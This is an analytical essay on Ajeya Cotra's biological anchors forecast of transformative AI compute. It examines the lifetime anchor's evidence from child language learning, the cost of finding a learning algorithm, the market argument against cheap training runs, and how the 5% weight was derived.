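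In the BabyLM challenge, an annual competition that began in 2023, entrants train language models on fewer than 10 million or 100 million words and compete mainly on tests of grammar (*A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax*, 2026). *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025) reported that the most consistent gains came from new architectures and training objectives, careful preparation of the text and better-chosen training settings. In the second round, the organisers let entrants add images, to make the models' experience more like a child's. None of the entries with images beat the organisers' own baseline models, according to *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (2024). The organisers favoured the explanation that current architectures can't yet make use of the missing senses, but it is also possible that those senses explain little of the gap between models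 and children.

Models can learn a surprising amount of grammar from little text. *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument* (2026) reports tests of binding, the rules for which person a word such as "himself" can refer to. After training on 10 million words, models did better than chance, as four-year-olds do. But the models' accuracy levelled off at about 75% even with 100 million words, while children reach about 90% by age six.

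Knowledge of the world is harder for models to learn. Feng and colleagues trained models on transcripts of video recorded from young children's point of view in 20 families. A small version of GPT-2 trained on all the families' speech, about 2.8 million tokens, chose the grammatical sentence from a pair 67% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. It did no better than chance at telling plausible situations from implausible ones.

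Children also seem to get better at learning as they go. *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning* (Frank, 2026) analysed English, Norwegian and Japanese vocabulary checklists filled in by the parents of 1,841 children. In Frank's model, the odds that a child says a given word rise with age raised to the power κ. If every hour of listening counted equally, κ would be 1, and doubling a child's age would double the odds. He estimated κ to be between 10.6 and 13.3, so doubling the age multiplies the odds by more than a thousand. GPT-2 models trained on up to 24 million words of speech to children, about what a three-year-old has heard, had values close to 1 on a comparable measure.

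Frank suggests that children use the language they already know to learn more from each new sentence. This resembles the ability that Cotra expected to require meta-learning that uses a lot of compute. But children's memory and processing speed also improve in those years, and his evidence is how well a statistical model fits parents' reports, which doesn't isolate the cause.

These results support Cotra's view that sample efficiency would not improve quickly, but they don't test a brain-sized model. Feng and colleagues used a version of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters, while a human brain has 10^14 to 10^15 synapses. One commenter on Cotra's update expected a vastly larger model to learn equally well from far less data. The training text is also incomplete. *Specialization, Diversity, and Scaling in Child-Scale Language Models* (2026) used 4.67 million words of recorded family speech,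 while young children may hear tens of millions. It also doesn't treat GPT-2 as a good model of how children learn.

The competition also limits data but not computation. *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026) notes that entrants may go through their text ten times and use as many FLOP as they like. The lifetime anchor allows even more repetition, since a brain-sized model with 10^27 FLOP could go through one lifetime of experience about a hundred times. Such a model would have to learn from repetition much of what today's models learn from new experience. So far, models that go through 100 million words ten times have not matched a six-year-old on binding.

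## The cost of finding the learning algorithm

Natural selection produced the algorithm that a child uses to learn. Lifetime compute includes one run of that algorithm but not the work of finding it. An AI project that lacks a comparable algorithm must search for one, which takes either computation or researchers' time. If the search takes far more computation than the run, the lifetime figure of 10^24 FLOP is a poor guide to what the project would need.

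Cotra never listed the cost of finding the learning algorithm as a separate objection to the lifetime anchor, but parts of the objection appear in several places. Her correction factor includes a small allowance for babies' "baked-in priors." When she assigned the weights, she wrote that the anchor could be right if researchers could "relatively easily" design a large model that learns as efficiently as a baby. She explained why she doubted they could in her discussion of meta-learning and horizon lengths.

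How much there is to find depends on what evolution supplied, and neuroscientists disagree about that. A theory by Byrnes, described in an essay in Asterisk, divides the brain into two parts. One part, which includes the neocortex, starts out much like an untrained neural network and learns from experience. The other, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, is mostly fixed at birth and supplies the rewards and other signals that train the first. For example, an innate visual system detects faces before the cortex has learned to recognize them. A 2023 study of mice found a disproportionate number of the brain's distinct cell types in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem, which suggests that more of the brain's evolved detail is in the systems that supply the training signals than in the part that learns.

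If this is right, the learning algorithm itself may be fairly simple and therefore easier to find. But children may learn language from so little speech partly because certain signals draw their attention to faces and voices as babies. If so, an AI project would also need a substitute for those signals. The essay supports the theory but describes its details as far from validated.

### Why the search seemed to need long horizons

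Meta-learning uses gradient descent to search for a model that learns faster than gradient descent does. The search has to compare candidates, and Cotra looked to evolution for an idea of how long each comparison might take.

Cotra noted that many animals can learn things their ancestors never had to do. Dogs, for example, can learn over several months to guide blind people or herd sheep. She thought natural selection had probably tuned the brain's architecture, its motivation and attention systems, and childhood development over hundreds of millions of generations, partly to make animals better learners. Because a typical generation lasted several months or years, it might take months or years of a model's experience to tell which of two similar models was the better learner. The long-horizon hypothesis bases its median of about one subjective year on this argument.

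This takes only the length of each test from evolution, not the number of tests. Cotra still assumed gradient descent would need far fewer tests than natural selection did, so she treated the evolution anchor as a separate and less likely hypothesis.

She described one possible form of the training, in which several copies of a model would compete and cooperate in a rich simulated world, in episodes lasting several subjective years. Training would favour whatever earned the most reward. OpenAI had tried something similar on a very small scale with teams of agents playing hide-and-seek, and the agents developed strategies and counter-strategies that nobody had taught them.

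Generation length is a weak guide to how long such tests must be. Evolution took a generation per test because natural selection works only through survival and reproduction. A researcher who wants a fast learner can instead set an unfamiliar task that takes an hour and measure the result directly. Cotra called generation length a "naive" default and believed the true horizon could be much shorter.

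The compute needed also depends on how much of the training requires long tests. In one case Cotra considered, 1% of the data must have a horizon of a year, so the average horizon is at least 1% of a year, or nearly four days. In another, a fraction q of the training goes to skills with the shortest horizons, the same fraction of the remainder goes to skills with horizons ten times longer, and so on up to 32 years. The average horizon is about 4.4 years if q is 0.2 and 15 minutes if q is 0.8, a difference of about five orders of magnitude in training compute. Cotra had no evidence that would fix the value of q.

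Cotra gave little weight to GPT-3 as evidence that meta-learning takes little compute. GPT-3 was trained only to predict the next word, yet it could pick up a pattern, such as translating English into French, from a few examples in its prompt. In her 2022 update, Cotra pointed out that a person who knew both languages would see the pattern almost at once, so the model was solving a learning problem with a very short horizon. She had not yet seen a language model learn an entirely new skill over many rounds of interaction, and thought her prediction that meta-learning would take a lot of compute had held up so far.

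Cotra later came to think that the first transformative models needn't learn efficiently. If so, a project could skip the search for an efficient learning algorithm, but it would have to pay to train its model on much more experience. The lifetime anchor's estimate could then hold only if a model much smaller than a brain were enough to be transformative.

### The genome anchor

The genome anchor is one estimate of the compute needed to search for the learning algorithm, about 3 × 10^33 FLOP, or 3 billion times lifetime compute. The search covers only 7.5 × 10^8 parameters, one for each byte of the human genome, but each test takes years of experience.

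Cotra interpreted the hypothesis in two ways. On the first, researchers would design an architecture that works like a genome, in which a small set of parameters determines the behaviour of a very large model. She doubted that anyone could do this within a few years. The networks of 2020 performed roughly 1 to 100 operations per parameter at each step, and a genome-like model would have to perform millions. Designing one would require much more knowledge of how a mind works than designing an ordinary network. If it were easy, researchers would probably have done it already to save computation. She also saw little evidence that gradient descent could search such a compact space effectively.

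On the second interpretation, the model is an ordinary neural network, and the size of the genome indicates only how much of its training must consist of long tests. Cotra found this more plausible, but she thought that if either version were true, meta-learning should already have produced better results. Mice have genomes of essentially the same size as ours. She calculated that if the cost of learning to learn depends on the genome, a model that picks up new video games as quickly as a person would cost about $2.25 million to train, compared with $200 million for an ordinary network. Nobody had built one despite various attempts, which she took as substantial evidence against the hypothesis.

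The two figures rest on different assumptions, which weakens the evidence. For the ordinary network, Cotra used her scaling formula, which requires about 20 pieces of feedback per parameter at that size, but for the genome-sized model she assumed only one. If the formula applies to both, the genome-sized model needs about 8 × 10^24 FLOP, which would cost nearly $80 million, a third of the cost of the ordinary network, which had four times as many parameters. At that price, the absence of a model that masters video games is little evidence about the genome anchor.

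### The evolution anchor

The evolution anchor, about 10^41 FLOP, applies if researchers can do no better than repeat natural selection, starting from something as primitive as a few dozen randomly connected neurons.

Most of that comes from very small animals. Cotra estimates that the world's nematode worms, at roughly 10,000 FLOP/s each, together perform slightly more computation than its 7 billion people. For most of evolutionary history, there were no people.

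She thought researchers could probably do better than evolution. Natural populations are as large as their environment can support, which is probably far larger than an efficient search would need. Whether an animal reproduces also depends heavily on luck, while researchers could test directly for the abilities they want. Machine learning had already made good progress on abilities that took evolution a very long time to produce, such as recognising objects and controlling movement. Training AlphaStar took less computation than all the world's nervous systems perform in one second. If machine learning were no more efficient than evolution, AlphaStar should have been about as capable as the first tiny, jellyfish-like animals with neurons.

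In *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, Ahuja and Schmidt checked the figure by taking the total energy that the Earth has received from the Sun and calculating how much computation it could have powered. Their intended upper bound is 6 × 10^40 FLOP if living things turned energy into computation as efficiently as a human brain, and 2 × 10^40 FLOP if they did so as efficiently as a whole human body. These bounds are lower than Cotra's estimate by a factor of two to five, a difference that hardly matters when the search is supposed to take 10^17 times as much computation as a human upbringing.

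A potentially larger error is that the 10^41 FLOP estimate counts only the computation inside nervous systems. Animals evolved in the real world, but a computer would also have to simulate their environment. Ahuja and Schmidt had hoped to estimate how much computation this would take but made little progress. Cotra expected simulating an environment to take much less computation than running the model that acts in it. That is reasonable for a brain-sized model running at 10^16 FLOP per second, but hard to believe for a worm's nervous system at 10,000 FLOP per second.

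### Roodman's two levels of training

David Roodman, who reviewed a draft of the report in April 2020, proposed combining the search for a learning algorithm with the learning that happens in a lifetime, in a single model with two levels of training. At the inner level, a network adjusts its parameters as it learns, much as an animal learns while it grows up. The outer level adjusts the *hyperparameters*, the settings that determine what kind of learner the network is. Evolution did this for animals, and AI researchers do it when they try out different designs. Each step of the outer level is one complete run of the inner level, which involves a huge number of small adjustments.

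In its simplest form, the cost is then

total FLOP = number of designs tried × FLOP for each lifetime of learning

The lifetime anchor is the special case in which the first design works. If each trial uses the 10^24 FLOP of a human upbringing, the other estimates correspond to the following numbers of trials.

| Estimate | Total FLOP | Equivalent number of human upbringings |
| --- | --- | --- |
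| Lifetime compute, with no search | 10^24 | 1 |
| Lifetime anchor, after Cotra's correction | 10^27 to 10^28 | 1,000 to 10,000 |
| Genome anchor | 3 × 10^33 | 3 billion |
| Long-horizon neural network | 10^38 | 10^14 |
| Evolution anchor | 10^41 | 10^17 |

The second row shows that the lifetime anchor includes enough compute for a modest search. Cotra meant her correction to cover inefficient learning, but if researchers found an algorithm as efficient as the brain's, the same compute would allow at least a thousand full-length trials. One of Cotra's readers reported that Byrnes expected 10 to 100 trials to be enough, which would take 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP. The need to search therefore counts against the lifetime anchor only if the search takes many thousands of full-length trials.

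Roodman also objected to how Cotra combined her hypotheses. He regarded the anchors as uncertain measurements of the same quantity, in which case the correct method is to multiply the probability curves and rescale the result. Cotra took a weighted average instead. For two bell curves of equal width, centred on 10^27 and 10^41 FLOP, the average has two peaks, but the product has a single peak at 10^34. Roodman accepted that the answer could fall where both curves were low, because it would be the least unlikely value given both.

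Several readers replied that the anchors are rival accounts of what the first transformative model will be like, not measurements. At most one of them can be right about the minimum computation, so these readers considered a weighted average the right method. They seem to have read Cotra's weights correctly. But Roodman's two-level model doesn't depend on his view about averaging, and it shows that the lifetime and evolution anchors differ mainly in how many designs somebody has to try.

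### Lin's doubt that there is a space to search

All these estimates assume that a large enough search would succeed. Jennifer Lin questioned this in an April 2022 review. To automate the search, researchers must first specify a set of possible architectures. The set has to include one that can become transformative, and it has to be small or orderly enough for a computer to find that architecture. Lin argued that nobody knows how to specify such a set. If the set is too broad, the search may never reach the right design, even with more computation than evolution used.

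This matters most for the evolution anchor, which many readers treat as a rough upper limit. Cotra gave a 10% probability that the requirement is larger than that. She thought 25% would be defensible, but didn't see how anyone could defend 50% or more. Lin's position comes close to such a defence. According to one commenter, Lin gives about a 50% chance that the brain has some special ingredient that such a search would miss, while Cotra gives 10% and the commenter gives at most 5%. Lin accepted this description, and added that her examples were preliminary and that Cotra's calculations may hardly change the minds of people who start out thinking a special ingredient is likely.

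Her doubt makes the lifetime anchor less likely if researchers depend on automated search, because a search that can't succeed is a bigger problem than an expensive one. It matters less if researchers work out the algorithm themselves, since they can write down a good architecture without describing every possible one.

### Finding the algorithm by thought

Byrnes expects researchers to do that. In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (artificial general intelligence; 2021), he compared the human genome to the source code of a machine-learning program. Learning within a lifetime then corresponds to training, and an adult's thinking to the trained model. No part of training corresponds to evolution, because programmers wrote the code. On this view, finding the learning algorithm takes research time and some test runs. The size of the genome limits how long the program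 needs to be, but it isn't an estimate of how many parameters a computer would have to find.

Byrnes's evidence is partly historical. People invented all the well-known learning algorithms, and automated searches at most adjusted a few of their settings. AlphaStar's learning algorithm had many components, and as far as he could tell, people had designed every one. Engineers in other fields have worked the same way. To build a machine with flapping wings, they studied birds and aerodynamics rather than evolving simulated machines over thousands of generations.

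Byrnes also argued that this pattern arises because automated design works best for algorithms that take little compute to run and are too complicated for people to write. An image-recognition program is a good example, because it can run thousands of times a second and needs to contain a vast amount of detail about things like the shapes and colours of trucks. A single run of a learning algorithm, by contrast, can occupy a supercomputer for weeks, but the principles behind the algorithm are simple and general, such as expecting to see again what one has seen before.

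The length of each run would also make an automated search very slow. Byrnes expected a run to take at least weeks or months, and perhaps more than a year, if every candidate algorithm has to build up a common-sense understanding of the world from nothing. Over a normal research programme, the search would receive only dozens of bits of information, enough to adjust a few settings but not to invent a new algorithm. Programmers would study each result, think about what went wrong and change the design rather than wait decades for the search to finish.

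Cotra partly answers Byrnes's point about speed in her long-horizon scenario. She assumed a model would run thousands of times faster than a person, so a few subjective years might pass in a few hours. Researchers could also test many candidates at once, as evolution does. But both measures take enormous amounts of hardware, which is why the estimates for long horizons are so large. Byrnes's point therefore shows that an automated search would be impractical on a small budget, which is close to what Cotra believed.

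Byrnes also expected the algorithm to run more slowly if an automated search found it. A search within a neural network has to build everything out of the network's own operations, which are mostly matrix multiplications. If the algorithm needs to sort a list, the search may find a roundabout way to sort by matrix multiplication, while a programmer would use the chip's fast built-in operations. Byrnes thought the algorithm could run orders of magnitude faster if people designed it.

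Byrnes's view fits fairly well with the "bitter lesson", the computer scientist Rich Sutton's observation that simple, general methods using a lot of computation tend to beat methods that people have built their own knowledge into, although one commenter complained that Byrnes had ignored it. The general methods that won, including gradient descent and the transformer architecture behind GPT-3, are simple learning algorithms that people invented. Those algorithms then found the detailed knowledge by automated search.

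Byrnes thought his argument was weakest for a search that produces a model with extensive knowledge and the ability to keep learning. GPT-3 already had part of this. He doubted that training would produce the rest, because the more a model already knows, the less it gains in training from learning something new. He also argued that researchers would have to solve open-ended learning twice, once in the algorithm they wrote and once in the algorithm it found. He acknowledged that neither argument was conclusive. If such a search does work, it may take no more compute than training a large language model, and generation-length horizons would have been the wrong way to estimate that compute.

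### Paying in research instead of computation

Computation and understanding are partly interchangeable. Alexander wrote on Astral Codex Ten that people who have no idea what they are doing can more or less re-run evolution until something good comes out. The search-cost argument is sound for such researchers, or for anyone who needs a design too intricate for people to understand. It fails if the algorithm is simple enough for someone to work out and write down, because lifetime compute may then be nearly all the compute needed.

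Byrnes makes a good case that people will design the algorithm, but he doesn't show that they will do it soon. By 2020, neither hand design nor automated search had produced a general learner as efficient as a person. His explanation, that better algorithms remain to be invented just as the transformer did in 2015, is plausible but doesn't indicate when someone will invent them.

The date of discovery matters because Cotra's weights allow only two to five years of research after 2020. An algorithm discovered in that time would have made the lifetime hypothesis right, but her model would count one discovered in 2035 as algorithmic progress, in the half that forecasts how the compute requirement falls over time. In a passage quoted by Astral Codex Ten, she distinguished steady improvement from a "breakthrough" that makes an astronomically expensive or impossible training run feasible. Someone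 could therefore agree with Byrnes that training will eventually be cheap and still give the lifetime anchor a low weight for 2020.

Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* reports that a handful of researchers have left frontier AI companies because they believe human minds have some basic ingredient of intelligence that training on text can't reproduce. They are now trying to work out what to build instead. If they succeed, the cost of the search will have been mostly salaries and experiments, and very little of it will appear in the FLOP count of the final training run.

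## The argument that it would already have been done

At 2020 prices, the 10^24 FLOP of computation in a human upbringing cost about $10 million, and a hundred times as much cost about $1 billion. Many companies could have afforded either. If a training run of that size could have transformed the world economy, one of them would probably have paid for it already, but none had. Cotra considered this "a major point of evidence" against the lifetime anchor.

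Cotra compared the lifetime anchor with AlphaStar's training run, which used 10^23 FLOP and cost about $1 million. Even with its median at a thousand times lifetime compute, the anchor's distribution gave a substantial probability that training a transformative model would take less computation than AlphaStar, and a large probability that a run costing $30 million to $1 billion would be enough. Cotra allowed that companies might have stopped short of transformative AI. But if it took so little computation, she would have expected somebody to have at least trained models with a massive effect on the economy.

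### Turning the argument into numbers

Bayes' rule is the standard way to update on evidence of this kind. A forecaster takes each amount of computation that might be required and multiplies its probability by the chance that nobody would have trained a transformative model by mid-2020 if that amount were enough. The forecaster then rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

Cotra approximated this with a simple rule. She removed all the probability below 10^23 FLOP and kept all of it above 10^27. In between, the share she kept rose in a straight line on a logarithmic scale:

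share kept = (log10(FLOP) − 23) / 4

The table applies the rule at AlphaStar's price of 10^17 FLOP per dollar. The last column shows the share removed, which under Bayes' rule is the chance that somebody would already have succeeded.

| Requirement (FLOP) | Cost in 2020 | Share kept | Implied chance that somebody would already have succeeded |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10^23 | $1 million | 0% | 100% |
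| 10^24 | $10 million | 25% | 75% |
| 10^25 | $100 million | 50% | 50% |
| 10^26 | $1 billion | 75% | 25% |
| 10^27 | $10 billion | 100% | 0% |

The rule is quite strict. It implies that if $100 million had been enough to produce transformative AI, there was an even chance that somebody would have done it by July 2020. If it had taken $1 billion, the chance was still one in four.

In the interview with Filan, Cotra made the same argument in dollars. She thought it very unlikely that nobody would have built transformative AI yet if it cost $1 million, but at $30 billion she was indifferent. At the rate in the table, $30 billion buys about 3 × 10^27 FLOP, slightly above the upper limit in her report.

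The rule removed 30% of the lifetime curve, 10% of the short-horizon curve, and less than 5% of each of the others, which hardly extend into the affordable range. Half of the lifetime curve lay below 10^27 FLOP. If 10 percentage points of that half had been below 10^23 and the other 40 spread evenly between 10^23 and 10^27, the rule would have removed 30%. Cotra's curve wasn't that regular, but the approximation is useful for testing other versions of the rule.

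In Cotra's charts, cutting off the lower end of the lifetime hypothesis's curve and rescaling the rest makes the curve narrower and taller, so the hypothesis looks more prominent after she accounts for the evidence against it than before. She made up for this when she chose the weights, by counting the market argument as almost a factor of two against the hypothesis.

### Prices and growth

Cotra had two related arguments that she didn't quantify. One was that the lifetime anchor conflicts with the efficient-market hypothesis, the theory that prices already reflect what is known about an asset's value. If a few hundred million dollars could buy a model that would transform the economy, AI companies were worth far more than investors were paying for them. So were the inputs to AI research, such as chips and researchers' time.

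The market argument also applies to training runs that nobody had yet had time to finish. A company needs years to assemble a team and train a model, but investors can buy its shares as soon as they expect it to succeed. If well-informed people had thought transformative AI could be built within a few years for a few hundred million dollars, share prices should have risen well before anyone built it.

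Chow, Halperin and Mazlish later made a similar argument from interest rates. People have less reason to save if they expect to be much richer soon or expect AI to kill them. Borrowers would then have to offer more to attract lenders, so a general belief that transformative AI was near should raise real interest rates (rates after inflation). But real rates on loans of 30 to 50 years were low. Chow and colleagues estimated that if markets were wrong, investors could easily make $1 trillion in US government bonds alone.

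The argument from interest rates also counts against Cotra's own forecast. When the three economists put her probabilities into a standard model of economic growth, it predicted real rates substantially higher than the actual ones. So a reader who trusts markets enough to dismiss the lifetime anchor should probably also expect transformative AI later than Cotra did. Finding her median date of 2050 plausible means believing that investors were giving AI too little attention.

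There is a good case that investors were overlooking the possibility. One critic of the argument that interest rates would rise if transformative AI were near pointed out that prices can only reflect what traders think about, and doubted that trading firms had considered transformative AI. Even if a few traders had, they would have needed enough money to move the price. Another commenter noted that markets reacted late to Covid and to the mortgage crisis, even though anyone with a brokerage account could have bet on them. Training runs are harder to bet on. A trader who thinks a share is too cheap can buy it, but someone who thinks a $100 million training run would succeed has to raise the money, hire the researchers and find the chips.

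Cotra's other argument was that technologies tend to improve fairly steadily. She estimated that machine-learning models were adding hundreds of billions of dollars a year to the economy. If the lifetime anchor were right, this could rise to hundreds of trillions very quickly, and world economic growth would jump straight from about 3% a year to about 30%. She didn't think progress was always continuous, but if AI was so close to transforming the economy, she would have expected it to be contributing much more by 2020.

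This argument is convincing for requirements close to the amount of compute developers had already used. If 3 × 10^23 FLOP had been enough, AlphaStar would have been very close to transformative AI, and some sign of it should have been visible. The argument is much weaker for requirements of 10^26 or 10^27 FLOP. Companies would then have needed three or four orders of magnitude more compute, and could have trained increasingly valuable models along the way. Growth might still have risen quickly by historical standards, but those models would have come after 2020, so their absence in 2020 is weak evidence against requirements of this size.

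### Whether anybody had looked

A company that can afford a training run has no reason to pay for it unless it expects the model to be valuable. When Filan and Cotra discussed how much developers would spend, Filan said he might pay $1 billion for human-level AI, but not if he didn't think the money would produce it. Cotra agreed that her spending forecasts assumed developers believed they had a good chance of producing something extraordinary.

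Developers had little basis for that belief before 2020. According to *Fermi estimate of future training runs*, the largest publicly documented runs as of 2020 were those for GPT-3, AlphaStar and AlphaGo Zero (DeepMind's Go program), and the computation for each cost only a few million dollars. As far as outsiders knew, nobody had tried a $30 million run, let alone a $1 billion one.

Researchers had also only just begun to measure scaling laws, which describe how a model's performance improves as it gets larger and trains on more data. Cotra mainly used a 2020 paper on language models with up to a billion parameters, whose results the GPT-3 paper extended to 175 billion. In May 2021, she told Filan that this evidence was still very new and came from only a few kinds of model. A company deciding in 2018 whether to spend $100 million on a single model lacked even this evidence. Astral Codex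 Ten later praised Cotra's report for having "nailed the scaling hypothesis", the idea that larger training runs would keep producing more capable models, which suggests that not every large company already believed it.

Cotra's own spending forecast supports the same point. She expected the most expensive training run to reach about $1 billion in 2025. On that forecast, nobody would have paid for a billion-dollar run by 2020, so the fact that nobody had done one is hardly evidence about what it would have produced. She could reply that companies would have spent more, and sooner, if smaller runs had shown signs of an enormous payoff. But that reply depends on the continuity argument, which is weak at that scale.

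A company would also have had to risk more than the cost of computation. Cotra estimated that a whole project cost 10 to 100 times as much as its final training run, though she expected the ratio to fall to between 2 and 10 as runs became more expensive. At a ratio of 10, a $1 billion run would have meant a $10 billion project. Google was then spending about $26 billion a year on all its research and development, so this would have been a very large bet on an untested idea.

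Companies had spent large amounts on other kinds of AI. When one of Cotra's readers asked which economically valuable models she expected to see before transformative AI became affordable, another reader pointed to self-driving cars, which had cost far more than AlphaStar and still weren't in general use. Another commenter doubted that this money had gone into large neural networks, and guessed that the cars' networks had less than a hundredth as many parameters as GPT-3. If he was right, billions of dollars of AI spending had produced almost no evidence about what a very large training run could do.

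Cotra also believed companies were missing other opportunities. She thought networks trained on short tasks, with techniques much like those of 2020, could automate more than 5% of the economically valuable work people did, or make it far more efficient. Her examples included customer service, routine coding and the work of a personal assistant. If she was right, anyone who built such systems could have made an enormous amount of money, but hardly anyone had done so.

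Some companies had started to respond to the opportunity. TabNine, a code-completion service that used a version of GPT-2, came out in 2019, and McDonald's had bought a start-up that was automating drive-through orders. But if companies lag several years behind what is possible, an argument based on what they had built by a particular month is weaker.

A company might also have deliberately held back. Filan remarked that transformative AI was worth $30 billion only to someone who thought the risk of a catastrophe was low. Cotra didn't expect the relevant companies to be so altruistic. Restraint is also a poor explanation for why no company had built transformative AI by 2020, because a company would first have had to believe it could succeed.

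### What money could not buy

Byrnes objected that nobody can run an algorithm that doesn't exist yet. If researchers still lacked a necessary idea in 2020, there would have been no transformative AI that year, whether the final training run would cost $10 million or $10 billion.

This is correct, but it conflicts with Cotra's argument less than it seems to. Her requirement allows for only two to five years of research, so an algorithm that takes 15 years to find doesn't affect it. The difficult case is an algorithm that researchers could have found within those two to five years. The 2020 requirement would then be low, even though no company could have bought the training run in 2020 at any price. Cotra's rule still removes half of the probability at 10^25 FLOP, just as it would if the method had been available all along and companies had lacked only the money.

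The same problem affects methods that were already known, because the definition allows time for trial and error. If experts starting in July 2020 would have succeeded with 10^25 FLOP, they might not have finished until 2022 or 2025. To finish by July 2020, a company would have had to start between 2015 and 2018, with older methods and more expensive hardware. If hardware and algorithms had been improving at the rates Cotra assumed for later years, the same run would have cost about four times as much in 2017 as in 2020. That is a modest increase, and the missing years of research matter more because extra money can't always make up for them.

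The strength of the market argument therefore depends on how the lifetime anchor might come true. Cotra thought the most likely way was a small model with quick feedback, which could be trained for about $1 million to $700 million using known methods. The argument is strongest in this case, because a company needed little more than money and the willingness to try. GPT-3 is a direct test at the cheap end of that range, since it was close to the small model Cotra described and wasn't transformative.

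The other way was to train a brain-sized model that learned from far less data than the trend predicted. Researchers would first have had to discover how to build one, so the lack of a transformative model in 2020 is only weak evidence against this version of the hypothesis. The case against it depends mainly on Cotra's separate doubts about sample efficiency.

### A partial update about 2020

Cotra never claimed that markets are always efficient. She told Filan that people who expected transformative AI within about five years thought she trusted markets too much and felt she was ruling out their view in advance. She admitted that she "sort of" was, though not absolutely. The rule kept three-quarters of the probability at $1 billion.

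The rule is also well supported at the low end, where the argument doesn't depend on investors being far-sighted. Companies were already spending a million dollars or more on programs that played games, with no prospect of earning the money back from the games. If training runs of that size could easily have produced transformative AI, somebody might have found out almost by accident. The probability below 10^23 FLOP should therefore be very low, although the evidence is imperfect because AlphaStar learned only to play StarCraft II, and a different use of the same computation might have achieved more.

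The rule is harder to defend for runs costing between $100 million and $10 billion. Nobody was known to have tried a run of that size, few people had reason to expect much from one, and there had been little time to finish it. A line that reached 100% at 10^25 FLOP instead of 10^27 would fit the evidence better. On the approximate version of the lifetime curve, with 10 percentage points below 10^23 and 10 more for each order of magnitude up to 10^27, that line would remove about 20% of the probability instead of 30%. Dropping the market argument altogether would restore only the 30%, which isn't enough to make a small weight large.

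One reader thought it unfair to use the state of the industry only against low requirements. He granted that the deep-learning boom was somewhat smaller than one might expect if transformative AI needed only ten times more computation. But the boom was also much bigger than he would have expected if transformative AI needed 15 more orders of magnitude, so he thought it should count against high requirements too. He thought both updates should be small, since both relied on guesses about what the industry would look like in the years before transformative AI.

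Cotra replied that the two updates need different methods. The argument that it would already have been done rules out only the lowest few orders of magnitude of compute, so it makes sense to cut that part from each curve. Doubts about the expensive end apply to whole hypotheses, so she could give those hypotheses less weight, as she said she had done for the long-horizon network and the evolution anchor. Her reply answers the charge of unfairness but doesn't show whether the cut at the low end was the right size.

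The update also applies only to 2020 methods, so it doesn't rule out cheap training runs with later algorithms. Companies have since paid for much larger training runs, which are more direct evidence than the lack of a purchase in 2020.

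## How the arguments became 5%, and how much the number moved the forecast

Cotra had no formula for turning her arguments into weights. She first estimated how likely it was that a very large amount of computation would be enough, then divided that probability among the hypotheses that required less computation. She considered the division more debatable because it depends on intuitions that differ from person to person.

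### From 90% down to 5%

Cotra first estimated a 90% probability that the evolution anchor's computation, or less, would be enough. She then estimated an 80% probability that the long-horizon network's computation, or less, would be enough. She called the long-horizon network a "naive default" that errs on the cautious side. It assumes a model somewhat larger than the brain, training tasks that last months or years, typical data requirements, and no shortcuts.

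She could think of two reasons training might need even more computation. Gradient descent might keep getting stuck on bad solutions, or her estimates might be too low, for instance because the brain is much more powerful than she thought. She saw no strong reason to be confident of either. Gradient descent had already produced models with many useful abilities, and their failure to learn new skills quickly might only mean that they were too small. Her estimates implied that the models of 2020 should be much less capable than mice and only somewhat more capable than bees, which didn't seem obviously wrong.

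She could also see someone putting the 80% closer to one-third. With her other proportions unchanged, that would give the lifetime anchor a weight of about 2%.

Cotra then gave 5% to the lifetime anchor, 20% to the short-horizon network and 10% to the genome anchor. She had not set their 35% total beforehand. She gave the medium-horizon network 30% because she thought researchers could quite plausibly shorten a lesson of several months to hours or days, but less plausibly to seconds or minutes. The long-horizon network got the remaining 15% of the 80%, and the evolution anchor got the 10% between 80% and 90%.

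Her figures of 90% and 80% therefore didn't require a small lifetime weight. She could have raised it to 10%, or even 20%, by lowering the long-horizon network's weight by the same amount. The 5% depends on what she thought of the lifetime anchor itself.

### A loss of 30% or a factor of two

When Cotra assigned the 5%, she described the market argument as "almost a factor of ~2 update" against the hypothesis. A few pages earlier, she had calculated that the same argument removed about 30% of the lifetime curve. These figures don't match, because under Bayes' rule losing 30% of the curve multiplies the hypothesis's weight by 0.7, while a factor of two would multiply it by 0.5.

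Working backwards from 5% gives the weight she must have had in mind before the market argument:

- With a 30% loss, the starting weight was 5% / 0.7, or about 7%.
- With a factor of 1.8, which is "almost" two, it was 5% × 1.8, or about 9%.

Rescaling all the weights to add up to 100% changes these results by less than a percentage point.

Cotra didn't explain the difference, so the possible reasons here are guesses. She may have made an extra allowance for her arguments about share prices and steady growth, which she never quantified. She may also have been thinking of the probability below 10^27 FLOP, which fell from half of the lifetime curve to just under 30%, a factor of about 1.7.

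The choice between them makes little difference, because the lifetime anchor would have had the lowest weight of the six even without the market argument. The next lowest, the genome and evolution anchors, had 10% each. A forecaster with no opinion about the six hypotheses might divide the 90% equally, giving each 15%. The market argument would then reduce the lifetime anchor to about 11% if it cut the weight by 30%, or about 8% if it halved the weight. Cotra's judgement that the hypothesis was implausible accounts for the rest of the reduction to 5%, and for most of the total reduction if the market argument cut the weight by only 30%.

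Her stated reason for that judgement was that machines need many more examples than people. But she had already used this evidence to move the centre of the lifetime curve from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP, so the curve should lose weight only if machines need even more experience than that shift allows for. By her scaling formula, a brain-sized model would need more, but a small model with quick feedback would not. Her case against the small model depends on her doubt that it could transform the economy.

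David Schneider-Joseph, a reader of Alexander's retrospective, raised a related problem with the size of the correction. He argued that most of Cotra's comparisons of human artefacts with natural ones have little to do with the learning algorithms of 2020, and would have given much the same answer 20 years earlier or later. Alexander passed the point on in *Open Thread 422* (2026) and asked whether everyone had missed it. The criticism of the artefact comparison is fair, though Cotra also used evidence from the models of her time, such as the amount of text GPT-3 was trained on.

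### What a larger weight would have done

If Cotra had given the lifetime anchor 30% instead of 5%, its contribution to the total probability at 10^28 FLOP would have risen from 2.5 percentage points to 15, because half of its trimmed curve lies below that amount. The extra weight would have had to come from the other hypotheses, but they contribute little at 10^28 FLOP. If the short-horizon network adds about two points there, reducing all the other weights in proportion would subtract about half a point, leaving a net gain of roughly 12 percentage points.

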